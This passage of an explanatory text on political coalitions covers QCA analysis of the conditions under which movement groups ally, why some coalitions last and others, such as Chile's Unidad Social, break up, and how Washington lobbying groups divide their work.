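| Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 0 |
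| Yes | No | No | 2 | 0 |
| No | No | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| No | No | No | 1 | 0 |

The effect of threats depends on ideology and resources. Among like-minded pairs without ample resources, all three threatened pairs form coalitions and neither of the other two does. Threats make no difference among the seven like-minded pairs with ample resources, which all form coalitions, or among the eight ideologically distant pairs, none of which do. Researchers who each studied only one of these groups would therefore disagree about whether threats matter, though each would be right about the pairs they studied. Across all 20 pairs, 58 percent of threatened pairs form coalitions, against 38 percent of the rest, but this average describes none of the groups well.

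Researchers also define the conditions differently. In QCA, they have to decide where a set such as "well-funded groups" begins and ends. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* (Rubinson and Ragin, 2025) uses age as an example. A researcher might count everyone over 79 as fully elderly and nobody under 60 as elderly at all, but someone who isn't elderly isn't necessarily young. Similarly, a group that isn't well funded isn't necessarily poor. A group that can spare one member of staff but can't afford a lawyer could count as well funded in one study and short of money in another, which may partly explain why scholars link coalitions to both ample and scarce funding.

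### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if the outcome never occurs without it, and sufficient if the outcome always occurs when it is present. In another of Rubinson and Ragin's examples, HIV infection is necessary for AIDS but no longer sufficient, because treatment now prevents many infected people from developing AIDS.

One case can disprove a strict claim that a condition is necessary or sufficient. The clean food campaign shows that a common account of the problem is not necessary. In El Salvador in the mid-1990s, unions fought privatizations without a strong ally in parliament, which shows that a threat is not sufficient. Confirming these claims is much harder, and social scientists usually settle for "almost always". Rubinson and Ragin, for example, accept a condition as almost always necessary if it is present in more than 90 percent of the cases with the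 outcome. In the invented table, close ideology passes this test because it is present in all ten coalitions, while a threat is present in only seven and fails.

QCA looks for sufficient combinations by comparing rows of the table. Ragin, who introduced the method in 1987, based the procedure on a simple rule. If two rows differ in only one condition, and both lead to the outcome, that condition makes no difference in that setting and the researcher can drop it. Applied to the table, the rule works as follows:

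1. Coalitions form in three rows. All three have close ideology, along with a threat, ample resources or both.
2. Two of these rows have both a threat and close ideology, and they differ only in resources. A threat with close ideology is therefore enough.
3. Two of the rows have both close ideology and ample resources, and they differ only in whether there is a threat. Close ideology with ample resources is therefore also enough.
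4. Both combinations include close ideology, so the simplest statement is that coalitions form when groups have close ideology and either a threat or ample resources.

In this example, a threat is thus neither necessary nor sufficient, but it is an essential part of one of the two combinations that lead to a coalition. Researchers who ask whether threats "cause" coalitions will have trouble describing this role.

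Real data are less consistent. Suppose one of the three threatened, like-minded pairs without ample resources had stayed apart. Only 67 percent of the pairs in that row would have formed coalitions, below the 80 percent minimum that Rubinson and Ragin recommend for organizations. They advise the researcher to return to the cases and check for a misclassified pair or an overlooked condition. For example, the pair that stayed apart may have had no broker.

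Each added condition doubles the number of rows. The five factors in Van Dyke and Amos's review would produce 32, so with a sample of a few dozen cases, many rows would probably be empty. The researcher then has to decide what would have happened in those rows. Suppose the invented sample had included no like-minded pairs that lacked both a threat and ample resources. A researcher who assumed that such pairs would cooperate could drop both conditions and conclude that close ideology is sufficient by itself, but that conclusion would depend on pairs nobody had observed.

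Rubinson and Ragin show how much these choices matter, using interviews with 39 Mexican women whom the United States had sent back across the border. Nearly all the women with little schooling, no job, strong ties to the United States and long experience of crossing intended to cross again, but this combination accounted for only about a quarter of the intention to cross. Adding conditions about the difficulty of the last crossing produced several more combinations. When the researchers allowed any assumption about unobserved cases that made the answer simpler, ties to the United States dropped out of two of the combinations. They thought this unreasonable, and preferred a version that used only assumptions supported by earlier research. They also stress that QCA describes which combinations go with an outcome, and that researchers have to study the individual cases to find out why.

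### The analysis of published coalition studies

In a chapter of their 2010 edited volume, Holly McCammon and Nella Van Dyke applied qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to earlier empirical studies of coalition formation. According to Van Dyke and Amos, who call the chapter a meta-analysis, plentiful resources together with congruent ideologies were often integral to coalition formation. Ideological congruence was critical, and was sometimes enough by itself to inspire a coalition.

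Van Dyke is an author of both works, so the summary is probably accurate, but it is not independent. It is only two sentences long and doesn't give the number of studies, the coding rules or the full list of combinations. The number of studies matters because a combination that led to a coalition in three studies out of three has much weaker support than one that did so in 30 out of 30.

The two findings are hard to reconcile if "sufficient" means that close ideology was always enough, because the analysis would then have dropped plentiful resources as unnecessary. But "sometimes sufficient" may mean that some coalitions formed when close ideology was the only favorable condition in the study, while others also needed plentiful resources. That reading makes the findings compatible, but close ideology is then not sufficient in the strict sense.

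Van Dyke and Amos don't attribute any finding about threats or social ties to the chapter. They call threats one of the most powerful incentives for coalitions and emphasize bridge builders just as strongly, but they cite other studies for both claims. The chapter's combinations may still have included threats and social ties, since Van Dyke and Amos summarize it in only two sentences and could easily have left them out.

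The result also depends on what counts as close ideology. ORS Impact cites research by Arttu Malkamäki and others in South Africa, where groups that agreed on a policy tool did not form coalitions on that basis because they often had conflicting reasons for supporting it. ORS Impact finds that partners more often share basic values. A coder looking for agreement on policy could therefore classify the same partners differently from one looking for shared values. In a 2011 study of regional planning in California, Adam Henry and colleagues found that organizations with similar beliefs worked together mainly because they avoided their ideological opponents. If that is common, coalitions may need an absence of conflict more than agreement, which would fit Whittier's view that groups with neutral ideologies can be partners.

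Cooperation may also be part of what brings groups' ideologies closer, as it was in the campaign against the Boston laboratory. Beliefs may also grow closer without any joint work. *Endogenous Coalition Formation in Policy Debates* (2019) presents evidence that participants work out who is on their side by watching the debate, then adopt beliefs from those who already hold strongly similar views. Coalitions in that research are sets of actors with shared beliefs, so the parallel with joint campaigns is only partial.

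### Coalitions that never formed

Most research on coalition formation starts with existing coalitions, which can make a common condition look like a cause. Suppose 80 of 100 pairs of groups face a threat, and one pair in ten forms a coalition whether or not it faces a threat. Threats make no difference here, but a researcher who studies only the ten coalitions will find that eight faced a threat and may conclude that threats unite rivals. The same share of the pairs that stayed apart, 72 of 90, faced a threat.

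The same method could even hide a discouraging effect of threats on cooperation. If three of the 20 unthreatened pairs had formed coalitions, the rate would be 15 percent without a threat and 10 percent with one. Yet eight of the 11 coalitions would still have formed under threat.

QCA doesn't solve this problem. If a researcher removes from the invented table the ten pairs that formed no coalition, only three rows still contain cases, and a coalition forms in all of them. Nothing in the data then contradicts the claim that close ideology is enough by itself, or even that any two rivals will cooperate. The finding that close ideology is sometimes enough therefore depends heavily on how many failures McCammon and Van Dyke had among their cases. Successes alone can still show that a condition isn't necessary, since that takes only one coalition that formed without it.

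Cases where no coalition formed are only useful if the groups might have cooperated, and Rubinson and Ragin recommend choosing cases that all appear to be candidates for the outcome. Including groups with opposed goals, such as supporters and opponents of LGBT rights, would add failures that everyone expected. Likely partners that stayed apart are harder to find. A failed attempt may leave minutes, letters and annoyed participants, but when two groups never consider cooperating, there is usually no evidence for a historian to find. Ferree and Roth could study the Berlin day care workers partly because a strike is a public event.

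### What the sources leave out

Researchers who code published studies depend on what the original authors chose to write about. Someone writing about brokers, for example, may not mention money. If the coder records this as a lack of resources, the analysis will include a coalition that appears to have formed without them. If the coder leaves the study out, the sample shrinks and may become less representative. The original authors also knew whether the coalition had formed. They may have paid more attention to the partners' similarities if it had and to their quarrels if it hadn't, which would make close ideology look more important than it was.

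The studies cover some movements better than others. Van Dyke and Amos list about 100 works by movement, including 16 on women's and reproductive rights and seven on the conservative right, and in one of those seven, Whittier's, one of the two camps was feminist. The few studies of the right include Larry Isaac's chapter, in the volume Van Dyke and McCammon edited, on armed coalitions against labor in industrial cities of the late nineteenth century. Pete Simi and Robert Futrell found that Bible studies, music festivals and internet chatrooms for racists linked skinheads, neo-Nazis and members of the Ku Klux Klan, whose organizations had historically been separate. Ties therefore seem to matter on the far right too, although contact at a festival is not a coalition.

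Much of the most detailed evidence on threats, money and brokers comes from the United States. Studies by Almeida in Latin America, Borland in Buenos Aires and Chang in South Korea suggest that some of the findings apply elsewhere, but none of them tested the same conditions in the same way.

Studies of protest events often rely on newspapers, which are more likely to report a large march than a small meeting. Suppose groups hold 100 protests alone and 50 jointly, and newspapers report a fifth of the solo protests and three-fifths of the joint ones. The researcher will count 20 solo and 30 joint protests, so joint protests will appear to be 60 percent of the total when they are really a third. If the bias is the same every year, it exaggerates how common coalitions are but need not create a false link between threats and coalitions. Such a link could appear if editors give joint protests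 extra coverage whenever a hostile politician is in the news.

### Studies that include groups that stayed out

Some researchers avoid studying only successes by tracking many occasions when groups could cooperate, as Van Dyke did with solo and joint campus protests. Others compare coalition members with groups that stayed out, as Borland did in Buenos Aires and Shaffer did among environmental organizations. These comparisons show which groups tend to join, but explaining why a coalition forms in one city and not another requires comparing places or periods. Levi and Murphy come closer to this by comparing successful and failed coalition-building around the Seattle protests, as does Almeida by comparing two periods in El Salvador. Such studies are a small part of the literature.

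Researchers can also map a whole field without starting from named coalitions. *Complex coalitions* (Malkamäki, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used statistical methods to identify coalitions among Finnish organizations active in climate politics. It compared how the organizations coordinated resources, what they said in the traditional media, and how they communicated on social media. The study found that taking links between these three settings into account made the results more valid. Two groups might look like allies in the newspapers but share no resources, which a researcher using only one source would miss.

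Another useful check is to reanalyze the same data with a different method. *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, by Giugni and Yamasaki, does this for a different question, whether movements change government policy. It uses QCA to test whether the findings of an earlier regression study of antinuclear, ecology and peace movements in three countries hold. The data on campus protest might suit a similar test, since regression and QCA could lead to different conclusions about whether threats matter only when groups already agree.

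Experiments would be the best way to separate the causes of coalitions from conditions that are merely common. But researchers can't randomly expose rival organizations to a hostile bill, and none of the main studies of movement coalitions is an experiment. The effect of resources would be easier to test. If 40 pairs of rival groups applied for money for joint campaigns, a foundation could fund 20 pairs chosen by lottery and count how many pairs in each half were still cooperating a year later.

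## Why do some coalitions last a day and others for decades?

Some coalitions end within a day because their members only wanted to hold a single event, such as a rally. A few last for decades, while others break up even though their members hoped to continue. This is partly because the conditions that bring groups together can disappear. Long cooperation also raises problems that hardly matter at the start, such as who may speak for everyone and who pays the staff.

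### Four kinds of coalition

*The New Transnational Activism* (Tarrow 2005) classifies coalitions that cross national borders by how long they last and how much their members put into them.

| Type | Duration | Involvement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental coalition | Short | Low | Polish farmers and American animal welfare campaigners against a pork company |
| Event coalition | Short | High | The 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization |
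| Federation | Long | Low | The European Environmental Bureau |
| Campaign coalition | Long | High | The International Campaign to Ban Landmines |

Researchers often use "event coalition" more loosely than Tarrow does, for any coalition that forms around a single action. Groups that sign a joint letter are an event coalition in this sense, but signing takes so little work that they fit his instrumental type better.

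In the Polish case, the Animal Welfare Institute, an American group, joined the farmers' movement Samoobrona to keep the American company Smithfield from bringing industrial hog farming to Poland. In September 1999 the institute sponsored a tour of five American states where such farming had done severe damage. It then made a video that Samoobrona distributed during parliamentary elections. The agriculture ministry refused to support Smithfield's plans, and the company gave up, at least for a time.

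A brief coalition can still have lasting results. One coalition that Tarrow classes as brief brought together American students and labor groups to support strikers at Kukdong, a clothing factory in Mexico that supplied Nike. The factory recognized the workers' independent union, and in 2004 the union negotiated its second contract, which included a 14 percent raise.

The European Environmental Bureau coordinates the work of environmental groups in Brussels. Dues from members and subsidies from the European Commission keep such umbrella bodies going, but the member groups are mostly busy with politics at home and do not always support the work in Brussels. Many environmental problems are local, and the groups are not all working on a single campaign.

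Members of a campaign coalition work closely on one issue for years, as the groups that wanted to ban landmines did. They can also change where they apply pressure. Opponents of genetically modified food in Europe lobbied national governments over seed imports and the European Parliament over proposed labeling rules. Tarrow therefore considered campaign coalitions among the most fruitful forms of cooperation across borders. But his main example is a campaign that won a treaty, and groups that lose on a narrow issue may have little reason to continue.

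### After the Seattle protests

The unions, environmental groups, churches and students who protested in Seattle in November 1999 agreed on an opponent and a plan for one week. According to Tarrow's summary of Levi and Murphy's research, a broad coalition brought people to the city, organized protests and educational events, and dealt with the authorities. The organizers then lost control of a minority of protesters, and the police responded with violence and arrested hundreds of people. A second coalition, with some of the same members, formed to defend civil rights, and some groups that had been central before the arrests became marginal.

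Levi and Murphy name five conditions that affect whether a coalition forms and whether it endures:

- framing: members can define the issue in a way that gives them a common interest and compatible tactics;
- trust: their representatives think one another trustworthy;
- credible commitments: each group can convince the others that it will do what it promises;
- management of difference: they can settle tensions over goals, strategy, culture, ideology and structure;
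- selective incentives: each organization gains something for itself by taking part.

A week-long protest tests most of these only lightly. If the groups stay together, they have to keep promises on matters that interest only one of them. A union that marched against the World Trade Organization, for example, may expect environmentalists to help in its next dispute with an employer. *Blue-Green Coalitions*, an article on labor and environmental groups published after the attacks of September 11, 2001, includes such expectations of reciprocation among the problems of building these coalitions, along with differences in class culture and interests and the gap between local and national ties. By the time it appeared, the two sides were again in conflict over substantive issues, and the political climate had changed.

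Labor and environmental groups cooperated again, but on a smaller scale. In 2006 the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club announced a strategic alliance, which the Steelworkers hoped other unions would join later. According to Jeremy Brecher, who writes about the labor movement, the Steelworkers acted alone because the AFL-CIO had failed to agree on environmental issues. They rejected a "least common denominator" approach and took up global warming directly, although the subject had held back earlier efforts by labor.

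The Egyptian movement Kefaya found it useful to limit its goals to those all its members could accept, but it was making one demand of one president. Two organizations that expect to work together for years will probably have to face any subject they avoid at the start. Facing it later is easier for a pair than within a federation with dozens of unions, some of whose members depend on coal or oil for their jobs.

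Some event coalitions grow into lasting ones. Tarrow describes three ways this happens: members find new opportunities to act on, they create rules and regular meetings, or the experience of acting together changes how they see one another. The sociologist Donatella della Porta recorded an example of the third at a gathering of European activists in Florence in 2002, where a participant told her that it hardly mattered if one person had a photo of Stalin over the bed and another had one of Jesus, provided both believed in boycotting Nestlé.

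### When politics changes around a coalition

In *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), Heaney and Rojas studied what happened to the American antiwar movement as the Democratic Party regained power. They collected 5,398 surveys from demonstrators at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. They also interviewed movement leaders and observed events.

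Democrats made up 37 percent of antiwar protesters in January 2009, the month Barack Obama became president, and 19 percent that November. Over the same months, the share who belonged to third parties rose from 16 to 34 percent, according to *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), a University of Michigan news release. There were still wars to protest, since Obama had kept troops in Iraq and sent more to Afghanistan. Heaney and Rojas found that Democrats who disliked Republicans were more likely to attend, and they concluded that many Democrats had been protesting against a Republican president as much as against the war. Those Democrats stopped feeling threatened when their party won.

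The departure of Democrats can't directly account for most of the decline. Econlib (2011), an economics site, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the largest protest, in January 2007, drew over 100,000 people, and that protests were drawing only hundreds by October 2009. According to the same report, the Democratic share fell from about 50 percent to about 20 percent. If half of 100,000 protesters were Democrats and all of them left, 50,000 others would remain. A crowd of 500 with 20 percent Democrats would contain only 400 others, so almost all the non-Democrats had left too.

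Heaney and Rojas argue that the movement lost its critical mass. The largest and broadest coalition collapsed because Democrats withdrew, and smaller, more radical coalitions and separate organizations took its place. In February 2010 United for Peace and Justice, the more moderate of the big antiwar coalitions, announced it would become a network of its member organizations. People may also have stopped coming because the rallies were small, or because the financial crisis seemed more urgent. The surveys reached only people who attended, so Heaney and Rojas had to infer why the others stayed home.

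The antiwar coalition lost members who thought the danger had passed, while Feminists for Life lost its partners after *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a more prominent issue. Kelsy Kretschmer, in a 2014 study summarized by Van Dyke and Amos, attributed the group's isolation to a new boundary around who counted as a feminist. That boundary still mattered in 2017, when the Women's March on Washington dropped an anti-abortion feminist group as a partner.

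### A coalition that quadrupled in four months

Chile's Unidad Social ("Social Unity") broke up faster than either of these, when its cause was more popular than ever. In *The Formation of Crossmovement Coalitions and the Challenges to Their Endurance*, Maillet, Donoso and colleagues (2025) reconstructed its history from 22 interviews with leaders of its member groups, press reports and the groups' documents.

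The coalition began in June 2019 with an invitation from No+AFP, a movement organization that wanted to reform Chile's private pension system. No+AFP could act as a broker because its leaders knew the leaders of the unions, student federations, feminist groups and environmental organizations from more than a decade of protests. The groups agreed that the market played too large a role in pensions, education, health and other services, and that campaigning separately had achieved little. In August, 52 organizations signed a manifesto.

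In October a rise in the Santiago subway fare set off the largest protests since Chile's return to democracy in 1990. President Sebastián Piñera declared a state of emergency and deployed the army, and international organizations condemned human rights violations. Unidad Social helped call a general strike on November 12. Three days later the government and most opposition parties agreed to hold a plebiscite on a new constitution.

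By December more than 200 organizations had joined. The founders had relied on personal trust, and one activist told the researchers that the problems began when the coalition let in people they had no such relationships with. There are 1,326 possible pairs among 52 organizations and 19,900 among 200, so most of the new members could not have known each other well.

Decisions also became harder. The coalition made them in a large assembly, where, according to one interviewee, a group of a few people had the same weight, or the same power to veto, as a national organization. If any member could block a proposal and each had a 1 percent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass 59 percent of the time with 52 members, but only 13 percent of the time with 200.

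The plebiscite was the main cause of division. Unions and groups with ties to the established left saw it as a chance to win social rights and reduce repression. Groups closer to small, new political collectives thought politicians were using it to stall the protests, and wanted to keep protesting until they won a constitutional assembly with strong grassroots participation. Maillet and colleagues call the result polarization. They also describe "frame dilution", in which members still agreed on what was wrong with Chile but no longer agreed on what to do about it.

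In late November the unions in the coalition met the interior minister to press for labor rights. Other members complained that the unions had acted as if they represented everyone and had not been open about what they discussed. The coalition then divided itself by field into 14 blocks, which worked separately and sent their decisions to a national body. Two founding members, the high school students' organization ACES and the feminist umbrella group CF8M, still left after accusing union leaders of excluding them. No+AFP's leader, Luis Mesina, had also withdrawn to pursue his own negotiations over candidates, so the coalition lost its broker. The coalition was already weak when the pandemic reached Chile in March 2020, and by 2022 it had ceased its activities.

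Maillet and colleagues conclude that what helps a coalition form may not help it last. They contrast Unidad Social with the Boston laboratory campaign studied by Beamish and Luebbers, in which ties between the partners made conflict easier to manage. But the Boston coalition had one demand and a core of eight to ten leaders, and its opponent never offered it a role in writing a constitution. Unidad Social was also only a few months old when the protests began, and we can't tell whether an older coalition would have survived them. The researchers did their interviews about a year later, when members had already blamed one another for the failure. They also left out five of the 14 blocks, partly because some had formed late, so newcomers had less chance to answer the founders' complaints.

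### What keeps partners together

The coalition in Chile had no agreed rule about speaking for it. A simple rule would let any member meet a minister on its own behalf, but require anyone speaking for the coalition to get a mandate from the assembly first and report back fully afterwards. The Roxbury activists' veto in the Boston campaign served a similar purpose. Stephanie Ross, in work that Tarrow cites, argued that without rules for choosing leaders and settling debates, the most militant members can end up leading by default. In Chile, the unions took the lead by default, though they were among the more moderate members.

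Representatives also need to answer for what they do. Altemose and McCarty studied an interfaith coalition whose grassroots supporters questioned its representatives in accountability sessions. According to Van Dyke and Amos, these sessions helped keep the coalition's officials in line with its base. Similar sessions might have helped after the unions' meeting with the minister, but they could hardly have settled whether to take part in the plebiscite.

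Trust grows partly out of cooperation. People who have worked together can predict how their partners will react to a proposal, so they avoid some conflicts and settle others sooner. Pauline Cullen found that continued collaboration in a coalition focused on the European Union strengthened ties between individuals and between organizations, which helped keep the coalition going. Older coalitions may therefore be less likely to break up in any given year, though they may also have lasted because their members got on well from the beginning.

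Partners need something to do together when there is nothing urgent to protest about. In a study published in Mobilization (2025), Clara van den Berg and Swen Hutter interviewed 83 people about how local groups that supported refugees in Germany stayed in contact after activity had peaked. They found that local brokers organized practical support for refugees, held policy forums, and connected the work to wider campaigns for social justice, so people who had no interest in marching could still help.

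Shared staff can keep a coalition going between campaigns by arranging meetings and passing on news. Obach attributed the collapse of the Wisconsin Labor Environmental Network to poor communication, ideological differences and a decline in the staff support that its member unions had provided. These problems were probably connected, because a network with fewer staff is less able to keep members informed and deal with disagreements early. Relying on the unions for staff also left the environmental groups dependent on the unions' finances, which they did not control.

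Coalition members also have to remain distinct in the eyes of their own supporters. Hathaway and Meyer studied the campaign to freeze nuclear weapons and found that coalitions could survive for a long time through what they called cooperative differentiation. The groups presented a united front to their opponents, while each told its own constituents how it differed from the others. A peace group could defend the joint demand in Congress and still tell its donors why its own approach mattered. This is easier for groups in different countries, which seldom appeal to the same donors.

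### What it costs to last

A coalition that lasts can become an organization with its own staff, members and fundraising. It then competes with the groups that created it. Suppose ten groups share $1 million a year from the same foundations, and their coalition hires two people for $150,000. If the foundations pay for this without increasing their total giving, the groups' average income falls from $100,000 to $85,000. A coalition that attracts new donors does not reduce its members' income in this way, but the members may still suspect that those donors would otherwise have given to them.

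If members pay dues instead, each departure raises the cost for the rest. Ten groups would owe $15,000 each. If three left, the other seven would owe about $21,400 each, and some of them might leave too. Coalitions can protect themselves by charging larger groups more, but then those groups will expect more influence, and the smaller ones may object, as they did in Chile.

Leaders also have to reconcile the demands of their coalition partners with those of their own local members, which Kleidman and Rochon found was difficult for organizations in national coalitions. A compromise that took months to negotiate can look like a betrayal to members who took no part in the talks, and the longer a coalition lasts, the more such compromises its leaders have to defend.

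Permanent staff and rules can make a coalition slower to respond to political change, as Tarrow argued about federations. Some coalitions, which David Meyer and Catherine Corrigall-Brown call "paper coalitions", survive only in name. A researcher who measures endurance by how long a name stays in use will count them as successes.

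## When do lobbying groups in Washington ally, and how do they divide the work?

Most lobbying coalitions in Washington are easy to start and leave. A lobbyist invites other groups to a meeting, they agree on what to ask of Congress or a federal agency, and they divide the lobbying among themselves. The members may be companies, trade associations, professional societies, unions or movement organizations. Political scientists call all of these interest groups, and have mostly studied their alliances separately from the sociologists who study protest.

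### Who does what

Lobbying coalitions are usually informal, according to *About Coalition Lobbying* by SMACNA, an American association of sheet metal and air conditioning contractors. One person or group brings the interested parties together and keeps convening them to coordinate the campaign. The coalition typically has no staff or budget, so members use their own people to plan and do the lobbying.

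Some coalitions need more structure. ORS Impact's *Coalition Conditions for Success* (2025), a literature review of many kinds of advocacy coalitions, describes steering committees of leaders from different parts of a coalition that can act without unanimous agreement. In an "opt-in" coalition, a central body sets the strategy and the coalition grows or shrinks around each objective, so a member that dislikes one demand can sit that one out without leaving the coalition.

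Suppose 15 groups want Congress to spend more on research into a disease. A patients' charity convenes them and drafts a joint letter, and a medical society supplies the evidence. The lobbyists then divide up the congressional offices. A business association visits Republicans it has worked with before, a union visits Democrats, and a hospital association visits legislators with large hospitals in their districts. A charity close to its legal limit on lobbying can leave the visits to others and work on the research. The remaining groups sign the letter and pass on news.

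Political scientist Kevin Hula found different levels of commitment like these when he interviewed 130 lobbyists and interest group leaders in transportation, education and civil rights. His 1999 book, *Lobbying Together*, distinguishes core members, specialists and peripheral members, whom he calls "tag alongs". Core members do most of the work and in return have the most say over what the coalition asks for. Specialists contribute a particular skill or work on the part of a bill that matters to them. Peripheral members may do little more than lend their names. According to *Power to the Partners* (Dwidar 2025), Hula found that groups with policy goals join to save money, shape proposals and define the debate, while others join to get inside information or to show publicly whose side they are on.

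Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, measured how unevenly members share the work. They studied 74 coalitions that each included at least five of the 171 most active national groups in American health policy in 2003. They asked a representative of each coalition which members led it, formally or informally. On average, a coalition included about 14 of the 171 groups and had fewer than four leaders. The average group belonged to about six of the coalitions and led one or two.

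Groups that helped found a coalition usually went on to lead it, doing so in 102 of 136 cases (75 percent). Heaney and Leifeld's totals imply that other members led in only about 18 percent of cases. But founders were so few that they made up less than 40 percent of all leaders.

### Getting members to do their share

If a coalition wins, every member benefits, including those that did nothing. Hojnacki (1998), in *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances*, argued that concern for its reputation can stop a group from free-riding, but only if its allies can easily see what it contributes. In her data on five issues, groups were less likely to leave the work to others when the coalition coordinated its members' activities and when members interacted often. A convener who asks each group to report on its meetings with legislators therefore makes free-riding more embarrassing. Collecting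 these reports takes time, which an informal coalition without staff may not have.

Groups also seem to work harder in coalitions whose members have different party ties. To measure these ties, Heaney and Leifeld asked 95 congressional staff members (49 Republicans and 46 Democrats) how often they dealt with each group and how reliable it was. A group's score was the number of Republicans who called it a regular and reliable contact, minus the number of Democrats who did. The researchers then calculated the spread of scores within each coalition.

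Members were more likely to be leaders in coalitions with a wider partisan spread. Heaney and Leifeld had reasoned that groups may see a bipartisan coalition as more likely to succeed, and so as a better use of their staff's time. They had also considered that groups might hold back for fear of angering party leaders, but the data did not support this.

However, a coalition may be able to score highly on this measure without many members close to the Democrats. The Health Benefits Coalition, in which eight of 12 members were leaders, had a wide spread, but it brought together moderate and highly partisan business associations. Some representatives may also have named the best-connected members as leaders because their names carried weight, even if others did more of the work.

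Members that already shared other coalitions with their partners were also more likely to lead, though this result depended on how the researchers set up the statistical model. Sociologists have found that earlier ties influence which groups join protest coalitions, but this study provides weaker evidence that those ties influence how hard members work after joining.

### When groups join and when they work alone

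*Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone* (Hojnacki, 1997) is one of the most influential studies of this choice. Hojnacki argues that a group compares its chances of success in an alliance with its chances alone, then considers whether joining would make it harder to keep a distinct identity among other groups and in the eyes of politicians. She tested this with interviews and a probit analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no decision.

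Groups were more likely to join a coalition when they thought the organized opposition was strong. A group facing a powerful opponent may need allies enough to share credit and compromise on its demands, which it has little reason to do if it expects to win easily. Hojnacki measured groups' beliefs about the opposition's strength, so some coalition members may have thought it was strong because their partners had told them so.

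Groups were also more likely to join when an alliance included organizations they considered "pivotal" to success. When potential allies seemed to have little to offer, the drawbacks of joining tended to outweigh the benefits. A convener would therefore benefit from recruiting the pivotal group first, because others will want to join once it has. The pivotal group can then demand more in return, as Greenpeace and other international partners could when the Ogoni sought their help.

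Groups with a narrow interest in an issue tended to work alone. A coalition would ask a manufacturer that cares about one clause in a 500-page bill to support the rest of the bill as well. Groups that represent expressive interests, meaning members who want to support a cause more than to gain something for themselves, were more likely to join coalitions. Many movement organizations are of this kind, so their leaders may have more to gain from alliances than those of a typical trade association.

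### How opponents reach a deal

Some coalitions include groups that want different policies. The political scientist Thomas Holyoke studied how lobbyists decide whether to fight such groups or bargain with them. The lobbyists' own members want them to hold firm, while legislators may want a deal that ends the conflict and lets a bill pass.

In a simplified example, banks and insurance agents disagree about how freely banks should be able to sell insurance, on a scale from 0 (banks can't sell any) to 100 (no restrictions). The agents' members will accept up to 35 and the banks' members insist on at least 50, so no deal is possible. The committee chair then tells both sides that he will write the bill without anyone who refuses to negotiate. The agents' lobbyist concludes that accepting up to 55 is better than having no say, so any position from 50 to 55 is now acceptable to both sides.

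Holyoke's *Exploring Competition and Bargaining among Interest Group Lobbyists in Washington* (2005) describes a similar case from 1997. Alfonse D'Amato, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, pressed the Independent Insurance Agents of America to negotiate over new laws for the financial industry. The agents gave in, and their compromise with their long-time enemies, the banks and Wall Street investment firms, removed a major obstacle in Congress.

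A legislator can push a lobbyist this far only if the lobbyist's members have limited means of stopping it, and Holyoke's later article, *Interest group competition and coalition formation*, suggests that they do. Some members of the insurance agents' association may have been angry about the deal, but to do anything about it they would have had to learn its terms and then find new lobbyists or another association. A movement organization whose supporters can easily stop giving has less room to bargain.

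Regular contact with the other side can also benefit the group that maintains it. Hanegraaff, Pritoni and colleagues argue in *The Logic of Brokerage*, a paper on interest groups in Europe, that groups that broker between opposing positions can become political insiders on many issues. But their own members may see this as disloyalty, and their reputation may suffer. As with other brokers, their position gives both sides reason to question their advice.

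### Washington and Brussels

Lobbyists in Brussels build formal coalitions much less often than lobbyists in Washington. This was the main finding from interviews with 149 lobbyists about a random sample of 47 policy issues, conducted in the United States in 2002 and in the European Union in 2004 and 2005. The interviews suggested that one reason may be that members of Congress have to win elections, so they can use a letter from 40 groups to judge how voters and donors might react. The officials of the European Commission, who draft EU laws, do not run for office and may care less about how many groups sign.

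The standing federations in Brussels may be another reason. Environmental groups in different countries can already coordinate through the European Environmental Bureau, so they may not need a new coalition for each proposal. An American group that wants similar breadth may have to assemble its allies issue by issue. These explanations would be difficult to separate with 47 issues, because the two political systems differ in many ways.

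European groups form coalitions more readily on prominent issues. In *Lobbying makes (strange) bedfellows*, Beyers and De Bruycker (2018) examined 72 policies that the European Commission had proposed and linked coalitions to an issue's salience, meaning how much attention it gets from the public and the media and how important it is to the groups themselves.

### Seventy-seven tested hypotheses

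Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano (2025), in *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, reviewed 80 articles on lobbying coalitions published in political science and public administration journals between 1985 and 2023. Of these, 41 covered the United States and 25 the European Union. The review then focused on the 16 articles that tested explanations for why individual groups or lobbyists decide to ally. These articles contained 77 hypotheses, and the evidence supported 57 of them.

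| Explanation for joining or forming a coalition | Hypotheses tested | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker groups are more likely to join | 12 | 11 |
| Stronger groups are more likely to join | 7 | 5 |
| The issue is salient or contentious | 7 | 6 |
| People's values or personality favor cooperation | 7 | 6 |
| Groups are politically similar | 11 | 7 |
| Groups face competition or other external challenges | 16 | 10 |
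| Features of the coalition, such as the number of possible partners | 7 | 5 |
| Type of interest, such as business or nonprofit | 5 | 3 |
| Third parties link the groups | 3 | 3 |
| A group's strength combined with features of the political system | 2 | 1 |

The review's abstract lists "ideological affinity and issue salience" as main influences. The table supports salience, but "affinity" is misleading. The hypotheses that Pritoni and colleagues classify as ideology concern attitudes that make people willing to cooperate, like support for democratic norms, and personality traits like openness to experience. Political similarity between groups is a separate category, and the evidence supported only 64 percent of those hypotheses. Researchers have therefore found a cooperative outlook to be a more consistent influence than agreement with potential partners, though they have tested the effect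 of outlook only seven times.

The evidence on strength seems contradictory, because most tests of whether weaker groups join more often found that they do, and most tests of whether stronger groups join more often found the same for them. Hanegraaff and Pritoni (2019) studied coalitions as a "weapon of the weak", which lets groups pool money and political knowledge and shows policymakers that many interests support a position. But nobody will invite the weakest groups if they have nothing to offer. Pritoni and colleagues suggest that groups with moderate resources join most, because they are useful to others but can't manage alone. The hypothetical movement with five budgets produced the same pattern for a slightly different reason, since its poorest group could not afford to join. A study that includes mostly poor and middling groups would find that strength encourages coalitions, and one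 that includes mostly middling and rich groups would find that it discourages them.

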